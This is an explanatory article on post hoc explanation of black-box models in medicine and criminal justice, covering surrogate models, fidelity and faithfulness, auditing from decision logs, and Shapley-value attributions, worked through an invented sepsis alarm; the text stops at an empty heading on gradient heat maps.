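# Post hoc explanation of black-box models: attached explainers, surrogate models and their use in medicine

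## Black-box models and explanations made after training

A post hoc explanation is an account of how a machine-learning model behaves, produced by a separate method after the model has been trained. Hospitals and courts use models to estimate a person's risk of sepsis or of a new arrest, and many of these models give a score without a reason. One response is to replace them with models simple enough to read. Another is post hoc explanation, which keeps the model and tries to work out what its outputs depend on. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes post hoc explanation as the most popular approach so far in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. The paper also describes a deep pessimism about the approach, in medicine and beyond, and argues that this pessimism has gone too far.

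Post hoc methods explain a predictor, which *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines as a function *b* that takes a record *x* with a fixed number of features and returns a label. The survey writes this as *b*(*x*) = *ŷ*, where *ŷ* is the predicted label and *y* is the true one. A learner is a procedure that produces *b* from past records and their true labels. A predictor is also called a "model" or "classifier".

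### A sepsis alarm with three inputs

Sepsis is the organ failure that can follow an infection, and hospitals want to catch it early. Suppose that a hospital runs an alarm with three yes-or-no inputs for each patient: fever (*F*), low blood pressure (*L*) and age over 70 (*A*). Each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The alarm computes

risk = 0.10 + 0.20*F* + 0.10*L* + 0.40*FL*

and goes off when the risk is 0.5 or more. Age is one of the inputs, but it does not appear in the formula.

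| Fever (*F*) | Low blood pressure (*L*) | Risk at 70 or under (*A* = 0) | Risk over 70 (*A* = 1) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | yes |

The product *FL* equals 1 only when the patient has both signs. Without that last term, a patient with both would score 0.40 and the alarm would never go off. The term also makes the effect of fever depend on blood pressure. Fever adds 0.20 to the risk of a patient with normal blood pressure and 0.60 to the risk of a patient with low blood pressure, so how much it "contributed" to an alarm depends on the comparison being made.

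The reader has the formula. An explainer does not, and has to get by on past decisions or on new queries to the alarm.

The example is invented, but hospitals widely use alarms like it. Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018 and a revised version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were running the second version, and more than 100 organisations still had the first.

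### Secrecy and complexity

A black box is a predictor whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose reasoning they cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary. Some models are black boxes for both reasons.

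The invented alarm is a black box only because the hospital keeps the formula secret. Anyone with the formula could check a patient's score by hand. Epic's first version was closer to this kind, a proprietary logistic regression that was essentially a weighted sum of the inputs, so publishing the weights would have made it mostly understandable. The second version is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of a long series of small decision trees, and publishing the trees would help much less.

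Rudin points out that when a complicated model is public, researchers at least know which variables it uses and can study its parts. If a model is secret, they may not even be able to query it, however simple it is. She also notes that a rival can reverse-engineer a very sparse formula, so a company that wants to keep its formula secret has a reason to make it complicated.

Some people can see details of a model that are kept secret from others. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report that full details of how Epic developed the second version of its sepsis prediction model are available to Epic's customers, so a hospital that is a customer can read what a patient or an outside researcher cannot. Insiders have no such advantage when a model is hard to understand because it is complex. The designers of a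 deep neural network (a model with many layers of simple computing units, and often millions of adjustable numbers) may be as unable as anyone else to say why it gave a particular output.

The philosopher Anders Søgaard divides this second obstacle into two kinds of opacity, and Hatherley and colleagues apply his distinction to medicine. A model has inference opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it predicts a given output from a given input. This happens when the model has more parameters, the numbers set during training, than a person can hold in mind. A model has training opacity when experts cannot say how its parameters resulted from the training data. This happens because many learning algorithms are highly sensitive to small changes in the data, including the order of the examples.

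A model can have one kind of opacity without the other. The sepsis formula has no inference opacity for anyone who can see it, because four numbers and a threshold determine every result. But the formula doesn't show why the last weight is 0.40 rather than 0.35. If a learning algorithm set that weight by processing thousands of patient records in random order, the hospital could understand every alarm and still be unable to reconstruct where the weight came from. Post hoc explanation mostly addresses inference opacity. Both of Søgaard's definitions also assume that an expert can inspect the model, so secrecy is an obstacle that comes before either kind of opacity.

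### Four problems and the explanator

Explaining a finished black box differs from building a model that needs no separate explanation, but researchers have not always drawn the line in the same place. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, draw it by who made the model. In explanation by design, the data scientist who develops a decision model also develops its explanation, whereas in black-box explanation, the data scientist has to explain a model that others designed, generally without access to its training data or internals. On this reading, a developer who trains an opaque network and then fits a readable model to imitate it is still doing explanation by design.

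Three years later, a survey from the same research group, *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021), reserved the phrase for models that are transparent in themselves and counted every explanation of a non-interpretable model as post hoc. This usage is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on who owns the model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same test for software that analyzes tissue slides, counting a method as post hoc if it is a separate procedure applied to an already-trained model.

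Guidotti and colleagues break the field into four problems. Three of them start from a finished black box *b* and a dataset *D*.

In **model explanation**, the task is to find a second predictor *c* that people can understand and that mimics the black box *b* as a whole. A method *f* takes the black box and the data *D* and returns this copy: *f*(*b*, *D*) = *c*. A function ε, called the explanator, then turns the copy into a set of explanations that a person can read: ε(*c*) = *E*. If *c* is a decision tree for the sepsis alarm, *E* might be the drawing of the tree, or the rule "alarm if fever and low blood pressure, otherwise no alarm". In this definition the explanator takes only *c* as input, so its explanations describe the logic of the copy and are wrong about the black box wherever the two differ.

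**Outcome explanation** is less demanding because the user wants the reasons for only one decision, so the copy has to be understandable only for that case. The explanator now takes the black box *b*, the local copy *c* and the record *x*, and returns a single explanation *e*: ε(*b*, *c*, *x*) = *e*. For a 76-year-old with fever and low blood pressure, *e* could be one path through a tree: fever, yes; low blood pressure, yes; alarm. The survey uses the category more broadly than its formal definition allows. The definition requires a copy that can make predictions, but the survey also includes heat maps over images, which cannot make them.

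**Inspection** produces a picture or text showing how the black box works, or why it gives some predictions more often than others, without making a copy of the model. One common picture is the partial dependence plot, which shows how the average output changes as one input changes. For the sepsis alarm, if the four combinations of fever and blood pressure are equally common, the average risk is 0.15 without fever and 0.55 with it. The plot for age is flat at 0.35, which correctly suggests that age has no effect. The fever plot is easier to misread because its upper value is above the alarm threshold, although fever alone gives a risk of only 0.30 and never sets off the alarm.

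The fourth problem, **transparent box design**, is to learn a comprehensible predictor directly from the training data, without a black box. An explanator still produces the explanations, for example by printing the path that a case took through a decision tree, but it takes them from the predictor that made the decision rather than from a surrogate.

All of this depends on some models being readable. Guidotti and colleagues find that the literature recognises a small set of readable models: decision trees, rules and linear models. Researchers usually judge a model's readability by its size, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights. Size is a rough measure, but a tree with thousands of branches is in practice a black box. Rudin doubts that an all-purpose definition of interpretability can exist, because what counts as readable varies by domain.

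"Explanator" is also used more loosely. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) use it for whatever component of a system provides the explanations, and call the person who receives them the explainee.

### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

A surrogate model that copies a black box can be scored on accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy measures how closely a model's outputs match the true answers, while fidelity measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black box's. The same formula can work for both.

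Suppose a surrogate, a readable stand-in for the sepsis alarm, uses the rule "alarm if fever". Take eight patients, one for each combination of the three inputs. Three have sepsis: the two with both fever and low blood pressure, and the patient over 70 with fever but normal blood pressure. The original alarm makes one error, missing the last of these, so its accuracy is 7 out of 8. The surrogate catches all three but raises a false alarm for the younger patient with fever and normal blood pressure, so its accuracy is also 7 out of 8. The surrogate's fidelity is 6 out of 8, because the two disagree about both patients who have fever and normal blood pressure.

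A fidelity score depends on the inputs used to measure it. On a ward where only one patient in twenty has fever with normal blood pressure, the same surrogate would have a fidelity of 95 per cent, with no change to either model. Bodria and colleagues describe a version of the measure that compares the two models on the cases used to train the surrogate, which is an easier test than comparing them on new cases.

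To measure a model's accuracy, researchers must decide what counts as the true answer. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model against three established definitions of sepsis in the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The probability that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it was 0.94 under one definition, 0.89 under another and 0.85 under the third. Researchers can measure fidelity without defining sepsis because they need only the model's outputs. For the same reason, high fidelity doesn't show that the model itself is good.

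Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility to human readers, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses this definition. A surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still be unfaithful. If the alarm sounds for fever with low blood pressure, and the feverish patients over 70 on some ward happen to be exactly the feverish patients with low blood pressure, the rule "alarm if fever and over 70" will match the alarm every time on that ward, but it gives age as a reason when the alarm never uses age.

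### Scope and access

The methods also differ in scope and in which models they can explain. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, and a local one covers a single decision. A model-agnostic method works on any black box because it needs only inputs and outputs, while a model-specific method relies on the internals of one kind of model. Hatherley and colleagues give saliency maps as an example of a model-specific method. These heat maps mark the regions of an image that most influenced the output, and they work only for neural networks and other models of a similar mathematical form.

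Innani and colleagues treat these distinctions, and the one between built-in and post hoc explanation, as three independent ways to classify a method. In practice, however, most methods in computational pathology are post hoc, model-specific and local.

A method's label can mislead about whether it is model-specific or model-agnostic. Guidotti and colleagues observe that several methods published as explanations of neural networks only send the network inputs and collect its outputs, so they would work on any other black box too. *ReasonX* (2026) presents a method that reasons only over decision trees, but the method becomes model-agnostic if the tree is a surrogate with high enough fidelity to a black box.

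An outsider can't use model-specific methods on a secret model without the vendor's help, but an agnostic method needs only permission to send inputs. The invented alarm has three yes-or-no inputs, so eight queries would reveal its output for every possible patient. Epic's second version uses age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medications, procedures and earlier use of care, which have too many combinations for anyone to try them all.

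## What an explainer learns from: past decisions, new queries and model internals

Pedreschi and colleagues describe the problem of an explainer who did not design the black box and has to reconstruct an explanation from its decision records. Each record stores the inputs the black box received in one case and the output it gave. The difficulty of the task depends on whether the explainer can send the black box new inputs or has only a fixed set of records, and on whether the records contain every input the model uses or only some of them.

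### From records to a surrogate

The usual way to build a surrogate from records has four steps.

1. Collect records of past cases, with the inputs as they stood when the model gave its output.
2. Label each record with that output. If a record also holds the true outcome, set it aside.
3. Hold back some of the records and fit a readable model, such as a small decision tree, to the rest.
4. Run the readable model on the held-back records and measure its fidelity to the black box.

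The labels chosen in step 2 determine what the explanation describes. Among the eight patients used earlier to compare accuracy and fidelity, the alarm missed one case of sepsis, in a patient over 70 with fever and normal blood pressure. A tree fitted to the true outcomes could learn the rule "fever, and either low blood pressure or age over 70", which classifies all eight patients correctly. A tree fitted to the alarm's outputs would instead learn "fever and low blood pressure".

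The tree fitted to outcomes predicts sepsis better than the alarm does, but it explains the alarm badly. It uses age, which the alarm does not, and anyone who relied on the tree would think the alarm had caught the patient it missed.

### When two inputs coincide

An explainer needs varied records as well as correct labels. Suppose every patient over 70 in the hospital's log had a fever and no other patient did. The log would then contain only the first four kinds of case below.

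| Case | Fever | Low pressure | Over 70 | Risk | Alarm | "Fever and low pressure" predicts | "Over 70 and low pressure" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | no | no | no |
| Log | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | no | no | no |
| Log | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | no | no | no |
| Log | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | yes | yes | yes |
| New query | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | no | no | **yes** |

Both rules match the alarm's output on every record, including any held back for testing. Ten thousand more records from the same ward would not help tell them apart. The log covers four of the eight possible inputs, and the alarm's output for each of the other four could be yes or no, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit the log perfectly.

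The explainer can separate the two rules in the table with one query, about a patient over 70 with low blood pressure and no fever. The alarm returns a risk of 0.20 and stays silent, which rules out the age rule because it predicted an alarm. The rule "alarm only if all three are present" also predicts silence for this patient, so it remains possible. A second query, about a younger patient with fever and low blood pressure, returns a risk of 0.80 and rules it out. Both queries are useful because the remaining rules predict different results for them.

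Many feature attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to an output, depend on queries of this sort. In *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019) object that changing one input while holding the others fixed can produce an impossible patient, such as one whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic, and that a model's output may mean little for an input unlike its training data. Their method, cohort Shapley, uses only existing records. It starts from the average output over everyone, narrows the group to people who match the patient on one input, then on another, and credits each input with the resulting change in the average. Because the credit depends on the order of narrowing, the method averages it over all orders.

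If the four kinds of case in the log are equally common, the average risk is 0.35, and the patient with all three signs has a risk of 0.80. The average is 0.55 both for patients with fever and for patients over 70, because they are the same people. The patient's risk is 0.45 above the overall average. The explainer attributes about 0.22 of this difference to low blood pressure and about 0.12 each to fever and age, although age is not in the formula.

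*Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2021) applies the method to COMPAS, Northpointe's proprietary score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Race is reportedly not among the score's inputs, so any method that works by changing inputs must give it zero importance. The average Cohort Shapley effect of race on being predicted to reoffend was +0.067 for Black defendants and −0.101 for White defendants. This analysis can detect when a lender or a court disadvantages a group through inputs that correlate with group membership. However, the numbers measure how much knowing a defendant's race would change an observer's guess about the prediction, not what the software computes.

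### What each level of access permits

*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) starts with auditors who receive only aggregate statistics, which is less access than a log of past decisions gives. Alarm rates by age group can reveal a disparity, but auditors cannot fit a surrogate without individual records. Each further level of access makes more methods possible.

| Access | What it adds | Methods it permits |
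|---|---|---|
| Fixed log of yes-or-no outputs | Individual cases | Trees and rule lists that copy the decisions; comparison with similar past cases |
| Fixed log of scores | How far each case was from the threshold | Surrogates that copy the score |
| Queries at will | Outputs for cases that nobody recorded | Surrogates around one case; attributions from altered inputs; searches for a small change that reverses the output |
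| Gradients | How fast the output changes with each input | Many saliency maps and other gradient-based attributions |
| Weights and structure | The whole computation | Direct reading, if the model is small enough |

Whether the explainer knows all the inputs matters at every level. Someone who does not know that the alarm uses blood pressure cannot include it in a query and will also misread the log.

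An explainer can learn more from a model's scores than from its yes-or-no labels. If the sepsis alarm returns only labels, it gives "no" for three of the four combinations of fever and blood pressure. An explainer can learn that the alarm needs both signs, but not that fever alone brings a patient closer to the threshold than low blood pressure alone. With scores, four queries about patients under 70 give 0.10 for neither sign, 0.30 for fever alone, 0.20 for low blood pressure alone and 0.80 for both. Subtracting these scores gives weights of 0.20 for fever, 0.10 for low blood pressure and 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.40 for the combination. Repeating the four queries for patients aged 70 or over shows that age does not change the score.

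A model can be copied even when its scores are withheld. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained surrogates on predicted classes alone, and Carlini and colleagues used binary search to recover hidden scores from language models. If a user could move the alarm's threshold, they could ask whether a patient's risk is above 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.375, and each answer would halve the range of possible risks.

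Scores can also reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, though not always. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, simulated an auditor who checks one record at a time and stops once there is enough evidence to tell whether two groups' rates of favourable decisions differ by more than a permitted amount. Richer outputs could substantially cut the number of queries when the auditor compared overall rates, but they helped little when the true gap was close to the permitted amount.

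The paper acknowledges that an auditor who compares average scores this way is no longer testing the decisions themselves. Suppose every patient in one group has a risk of 0.10 and every patient in another has a risk of 0.30. The average scores differ by 0.20, but both groups get the same decision, because the alarm goes off for nobody in either group.

When a model has many inputs, the queries need to be well chosen. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) used a language model to choose them. A vendor can still limit the number of queries or charge for them.

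**Gradients and weights.** A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input changes slightly. If we treat the alarm's inputs as continuous, the gradient for fever is 0.20 + 0.40*L*, and the gradient for age is zero on every record, even in the log where age and fever coincide. Someone with access to gradients could therefore reject the age rule without sending any new cases.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, measured how much access to a model's internals helps in a harder setting. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by following hidden decision trees, each using one to four of ten named inputs. An AI agent saw a model's answers to ten random inputs, guessed the rule and predicted further answers. For models not trained to explain themselves, the agent was right 75.0 per cent of the time from these examples alone. Simple gradients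 raised this to 77.9 per cent, and relevance patching, a more elaborate gradient-based method, raised it to 79.7 per cent. Other tools for reading the models' internals gave no reliable benefit.

The gain was larger on the narrower task of naming the right inputs, where relevance patching improved a combined measure of precision and completeness by 16.8 points. An explainer that knows which inputs matter must still find the thresholds. Internals helped most when records were scarce. With three records instead of ten, the lead in accuracy was about ten points, and it shrank as records were added. However, the agent could not choose its queries, so the experiment compares internals with a small random log. An explainer that can pick informative cases might need internals less.

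### Distill-and-Compare: auditing from stored scores

Public debate about black boxes has often had to rely on records of past decisions. The news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores through a public records request to Broward County, Florida, but outsiders could not query the software. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for auditors who cannot query a model but have its stored scores, the real outcomes and some or all of the inputs.

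The auditor trains two readable models on the same records. A mimic model learns to reproduce the black box's scores, and an outcome model learns to predict what happened. Both are additive models, which sum a separate curve for each input (and, optionally, terms for pairs of inputs), so the auditor can subtract one model's curve from the other's. For the eight sepsis patients, the mimic's curve for age would be flat. The outcome model's would rise, because two of the four patients over 70 had sepsis, compared with one of the four younger patients. The difference would point to a risk that the alarm doesn't account for. If the scores and outcomes aren't on comparable scales, the auditor has to rescale the scores first.

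Tan and colleagues first tried the method on models they already knew something about. One was a published formula for predicting whether a person stopped by the New York police had a weapon, which used three circumstances with weights of 3, 1 and 1. The mimic recovered those weights and gave zero to everything else. Another was a risk score from the Chicago police, who had released 16 inputs with it and said it used only eight. The mimic assigned importance to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex.

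On COMPAS, the mimic and outcome models treated the number of prior offences very similarly but differed on race and sex. The mimic gave African American defendants and women a higher risk, and White defendants a lower one, than the outcomes warranted.

But the mimic copied COMPAS poorly, with a typical error of about 2 points on COMPAS's scale of 1 to 10. A random forest, which is more powerful but less readable, did no better, and adding 3,000 records reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98. These results suggested that the records lacked inputs that COMPAS used, and Tan and colleagues tested for such missing inputs.

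The test compares the errors of the mimic and the outcome model. Suppose the sepsis log has no column for blood pressure. A mimic that uses only fever would give every feverish patient a risk of 0.55, halfway between the true scores of 0.30 and 0.80, and so miss by 0.25 each time. For patients without fever it would miss by only 0.05. If blood pressure helps to predict sepsis, the outcome model will also make its largest errors on the feverish patients, and the two sets of errors will be correlated. For COMPAS the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13, and for the other three scores in the paper it was close to zero. The test can detect a missing input only if that input both affects the score and helps to predict the outcome.

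Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, considered the missing inputs fatal to mimicking COMPAS. COMPAS draws on a questionnaire with 137 variables, but the available records lacked all 12 items on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse. If those answers are correlated with age or race, a mimic will use age or race in their place, and its curves will misrepresent COMPAS. The same problem arose with the sepsis log, except that here the true input is missing altogether. The success in Chicago does not carry over to COMPAS because all eight inputs behind the Chicago score were in the data, so the mimic needed no substitutes.

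Rudin and colleagues instead tried to recover only the part of COMPAS that the records could support. According to its documentation, the score falls in a straight line with age. They reasoned that people with no criminal history should have the lowest possible score for their age, so these lowest scores should lie on a straight line. The scores actually lay on a curve, dropping by 0.056 a year up to about age 33 and by only 0.021 a year after 50. This argument works even when other inputs are missing, but it relies on assumptions about the form of the score that only Northpointe could check.

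The same paper found that models of the remaining score did almost equally well with and without race. Boosted trees, for example, had a typical error of 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. Rudin and colleagues hypothesised that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history. The missing questionnaire answers weaken that inference too. ProPublica's records don't settle whether race matters in COMPAS or hardly matters, so the difference between Tan and colleagues' curves is best read as a reason to demand the missing data.

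### Selected patients and changing models

A log that records every input can still mislead if it includes only selected cases. If the hospital stored only the cases in which the alarm went off, every record would show fever and low blood pressure, and the rule "always sound the alarm" would have perfect fidelity on that log. Milder selection leaves too few cases from some groups to learn from. In the COMPAS data, only 3 per cent of defendants were aged 18 to 20 and 0.5 per cent were over 70, and Tan and colleagues warn that the curves are harder to learn for these ages.

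A large medical log can hold less information than its size suggests. Hundreds of hospitals use Epic's Deterioration Index, which warns that a patient is getting worse, according to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reports that the software recalculates the index every 15 minutes and that details of its structure and training are not public. One patient therefore adds 96 records a day, most of them nearly identical. An explainer who holds back records at random would test a surrogate on patients whose other records were used to train it, so it is fairer to hold back all the records of some patients.

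Privacy measures further reduce the information in the data. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one predicting health coverage, and gave the auditor trimmed or anonymised records. Errors could rise sharply even though the auditor only had to estimate differences between groups. Reconstructing how a model combines its inputs requires more information from the same records.

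There are two proposals for getting better records. *P2NIA* (2025) starts from the finding that an auditor who does not know which cases a platform handles gets biased estimates. It suggests that the platform release synthetic records that imitate its behaviour while protecting individuals. The auditor must then trust the platform to produce these records honestly, and Zaccour and colleagues point out that organisations can release poor data to appear cooperative. Pedreschi and colleagues suggest instead that people subject to automated decisions pool their own records on independent "watchdog" platforms. This removes the dependence on the company, but the volunteers may not be typical of the people affected, and they can report only the inputs they know about.

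Finally, the model may change while the log is growing. Hall, Cox and colleagues (2021), in *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, warn that refreshing a lending model with new data can change the explanation for the same applicant. Suppose the hospital lowers the sepsis alarm's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 halfway through the year. Patients with fever and normal blood pressure, who have a risk of 0.30, never set off the alarm before the change and always do after it. A surrogate fitted to the whole year would attribute this difference to age if the later patients happened to be older. Dates in the log would expose the change. Without them, two records with identical inputs but different outputs would still show that either the model changed or it used something the log left out.

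## Explainers attached to a model: attributions, heat maps, counterfactuals and similar cases

Someone with decision records or query access can leave the black box in place and attach a second method that helps explain its outputs. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2024) describes this arrangement as two systems. The primary AI, the black box, makes the decision. The secondary AI generates a "representor", material from which a person can construct an explanation of that decision. For the sepsis alarm, the representor might be a score for each of the three inputs, or the record of a similar past patient.

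Muralidharan and colleagues also include LIME, whose representor is a small equation that imitates the black box near one case. Unlike an attached explainer, that equation can make predictions without the black box, so LIME is a local surrogate model.

Muralidharan and colleagues call a representor high-fidelity if it closely emulates how the primary AI reached its result. Their standard, which is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness, requires more than matching outputs. Their example of low fidelity is a system that gives reasons for classifying a bird in a photograph as a Western Grebe. A language model matches general facts about the species to a description of the picture, but nothing ensures that the classifier used the features the language model mentions. Similarly, a text generator attached to the sepsis alarm could correctly write that old age raises patients' risk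 of sepsis, even though the alarm does not use age.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Fever has no single contribution to the sepsis alarm's score, because its effect depends on blood pressure. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players, deals with this by averaging. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models under the name SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. The share of input *i* is

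φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The value *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are "present", so the bracket on the right is the change in output when *i* joins the group. The weight on the left is the probability that exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i* in a random order. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) equivalently describes the method as adding the inputs one at a time in random order and crediting each with its average effect on the output.

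A model has no setting for an absent input, so the explainer must substitute a value. The simplest choice is the value from a baseline patient. For example, the patient with all three signs has a risk of 0.80, and a baseline patient with none of them has a risk of 0.10. Age never changes the risk, so the six possible orders reduce to two cases.

- If fever comes before low blood pressure, fever raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.30 and low blood pressure raises it from 0.30 to 0.80. The effects are 0.20 and 0.50.
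- If low blood pressure comes first, it raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.20 and fever raises it from 0.20 to 0.80. The effects are 0.10 for low blood pressure and 0.60 for fever.

The averages are 0.40 for fever, 0.30 for low blood pressure and 0 for age. They add up to 0.70, the difference between the two patients.

Many explainers compare the patient with a whole population instead. If all eight combinations of inputs are equally likely, the average risk is 0.35. Holding fever at 1 and averaging over the other inputs gives 0.55, and doing the same for low blood pressure gives 0.50. Fever therefore adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.25. Low blood pressure adds 0.15 or 0.25, so its share is 0.20. Age still gets 0, and the shares now total 0.45.

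Merrick and Taly (2019) proved in *The Explanation Game* that the population version is the average of the shares calculated against each individual baseline. The whole calculation for the sepsis patient fits in a small table.

| Comparison patient | Their risk | Share of fever | Share of low blood pressure | Share of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Fever only | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
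| Low blood pressure only | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Both signs | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |

Every row is correct. The top row explains why this patient scores higher than someone with neither sign, and the bottom row explains why the patient scores higher than average. A nurse may instead want to know why the alarm went off for this patient but not for the feverish patient in the next bed. The second row shows that low blood pressure accounts for the whole difference between their scores.

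The choice of comparison matters in real data too. Merrick and Taly explained why a model had rejected a loan applicant. The applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio had shares of about zero when the comparison was with all applicants, but between 0.02 and 0.03, on a score of 0.28, when it was with accepted applicants only. An average can also hide large effects that cancel out. In their model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average share of only 3 rentals out of a predicted 210, but it had the largest share in over 60 per cent of the individual comparisons.

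An all-zero baseline depends on how the data is coded, so it is less neutral than it looks. If the hospital stored "normal blood pressure" instead of "low blood pressure", the all-zero patient would have low blood pressure and no fever, as in the table's third row. Fever would then get the whole 0.60, even though the alarm and the patient were the same as before. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, show the same effect with a variable for sex, whose share changes from 0 to −10 when they swap the codes for male and female. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point.

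The mathematical case for SHAP does not remove this choice, because the theorem behind it assumes that *v* has already been chosen. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the base value plus the shares equals the model's output; an absent input gets a share of zero; and if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share does not fall. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they ask researchers to report the baseline along with the scores.

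A reader also can't reuse the shares as a scoring rule. Adding fever's 0.40 to the baseline risk of 0.10 would give a patient with fever alone a risk of 0.50, enough to set off the alarm, but the real risk is 0.30. The sum is too high because the shares divide up one patient's score, and that patient's 0.40 for fever includes half of an interaction that a patient with fever alone doesn't have.

Three inputs give only eight groups to evaluate, but each additional input doubles that number. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 inputs. KernelSHAP avoids this limit by sampling some of the groups and fitting a weighted regression to the model's outputs, so it requires only query access. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate the values exactly and much faster. Someone who had the trees in the second version of Epic's sepsis model could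 use TreeSHAP, while an outsider who could only send queries would have to sample.

### Correlated inputs

In the hospital log described earlier, the patients over 70 are exactly the patients with fever. This is a harder case because the two ways an explainer can fill in absent inputs give different results for age.

Marginal Shapley values draw the missing inputs from the log regardless of the inputs already present. They give fever 0.25, low blood pressure 0.20 and age 0, as before. Conditional Shapley values draw only from records that match the present inputs. Cohort Shapley is a conditional method, which is why it gave age the same share as fever on this log, about 0.12.

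Marginal values have the advantage that an input the model ignores always gets zero. However, calculating them requires querying the model about patients who never occur in the log, such as a younger patient with a fever, and Mase and colleagues object to this.

Conditional values avoid evaluating the model on impossible patients, but they can credit inputs the model does not use. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that did not use body mass index. Conditional values still gave the index high importance, because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure. Merrick and Taly invented a hiring model that accepts every man and no women. In its data every good lifter is a man, so for a man who lifts well the conditional method gives sex and lifting ability 0.05 each, while marginal values give sex the full 0.10. The equal split would badly mislead anyone checking the model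 for discrimination.

The same behaviour can help an auditor find stand-ins for race or sex, as in the cohort Shapley analysis of COMPAS. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend marginal values for studying what the model computes and conditional values for studying what information its output depends on. That seems right, but it is not always clear which kind a chart labelled "SHAP" shows. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then suggested assuming independent inputs to make the calculation practical, which produces marginal values.

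Researchers have not settled on whether to use marginal or conditional Shapley values. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP use marginal values by default, and warns against treating the conditional version as the only defensible one. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. Because the true conditional distributions are usually unknown, it estimates the values with large models pretrained on tabular data.

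SHAP is very common in some parts of medicine but not in others. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, reviewed 75 studies of models that predict outcomes for intensive care patients with sepsis. Of these, 64 reported some form of explanation, most often SHAP. In kidney disease, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found explanation methods in only 16 of 169 studies, and seven of those 16 used SHAP. Mazza, Neri and colleagues caution that importance scores do not establish causes. Vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure in shock, may have a high importance score in a prediction of death simply because doctors give them to the sickest patients.

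### Heat maps from gradients

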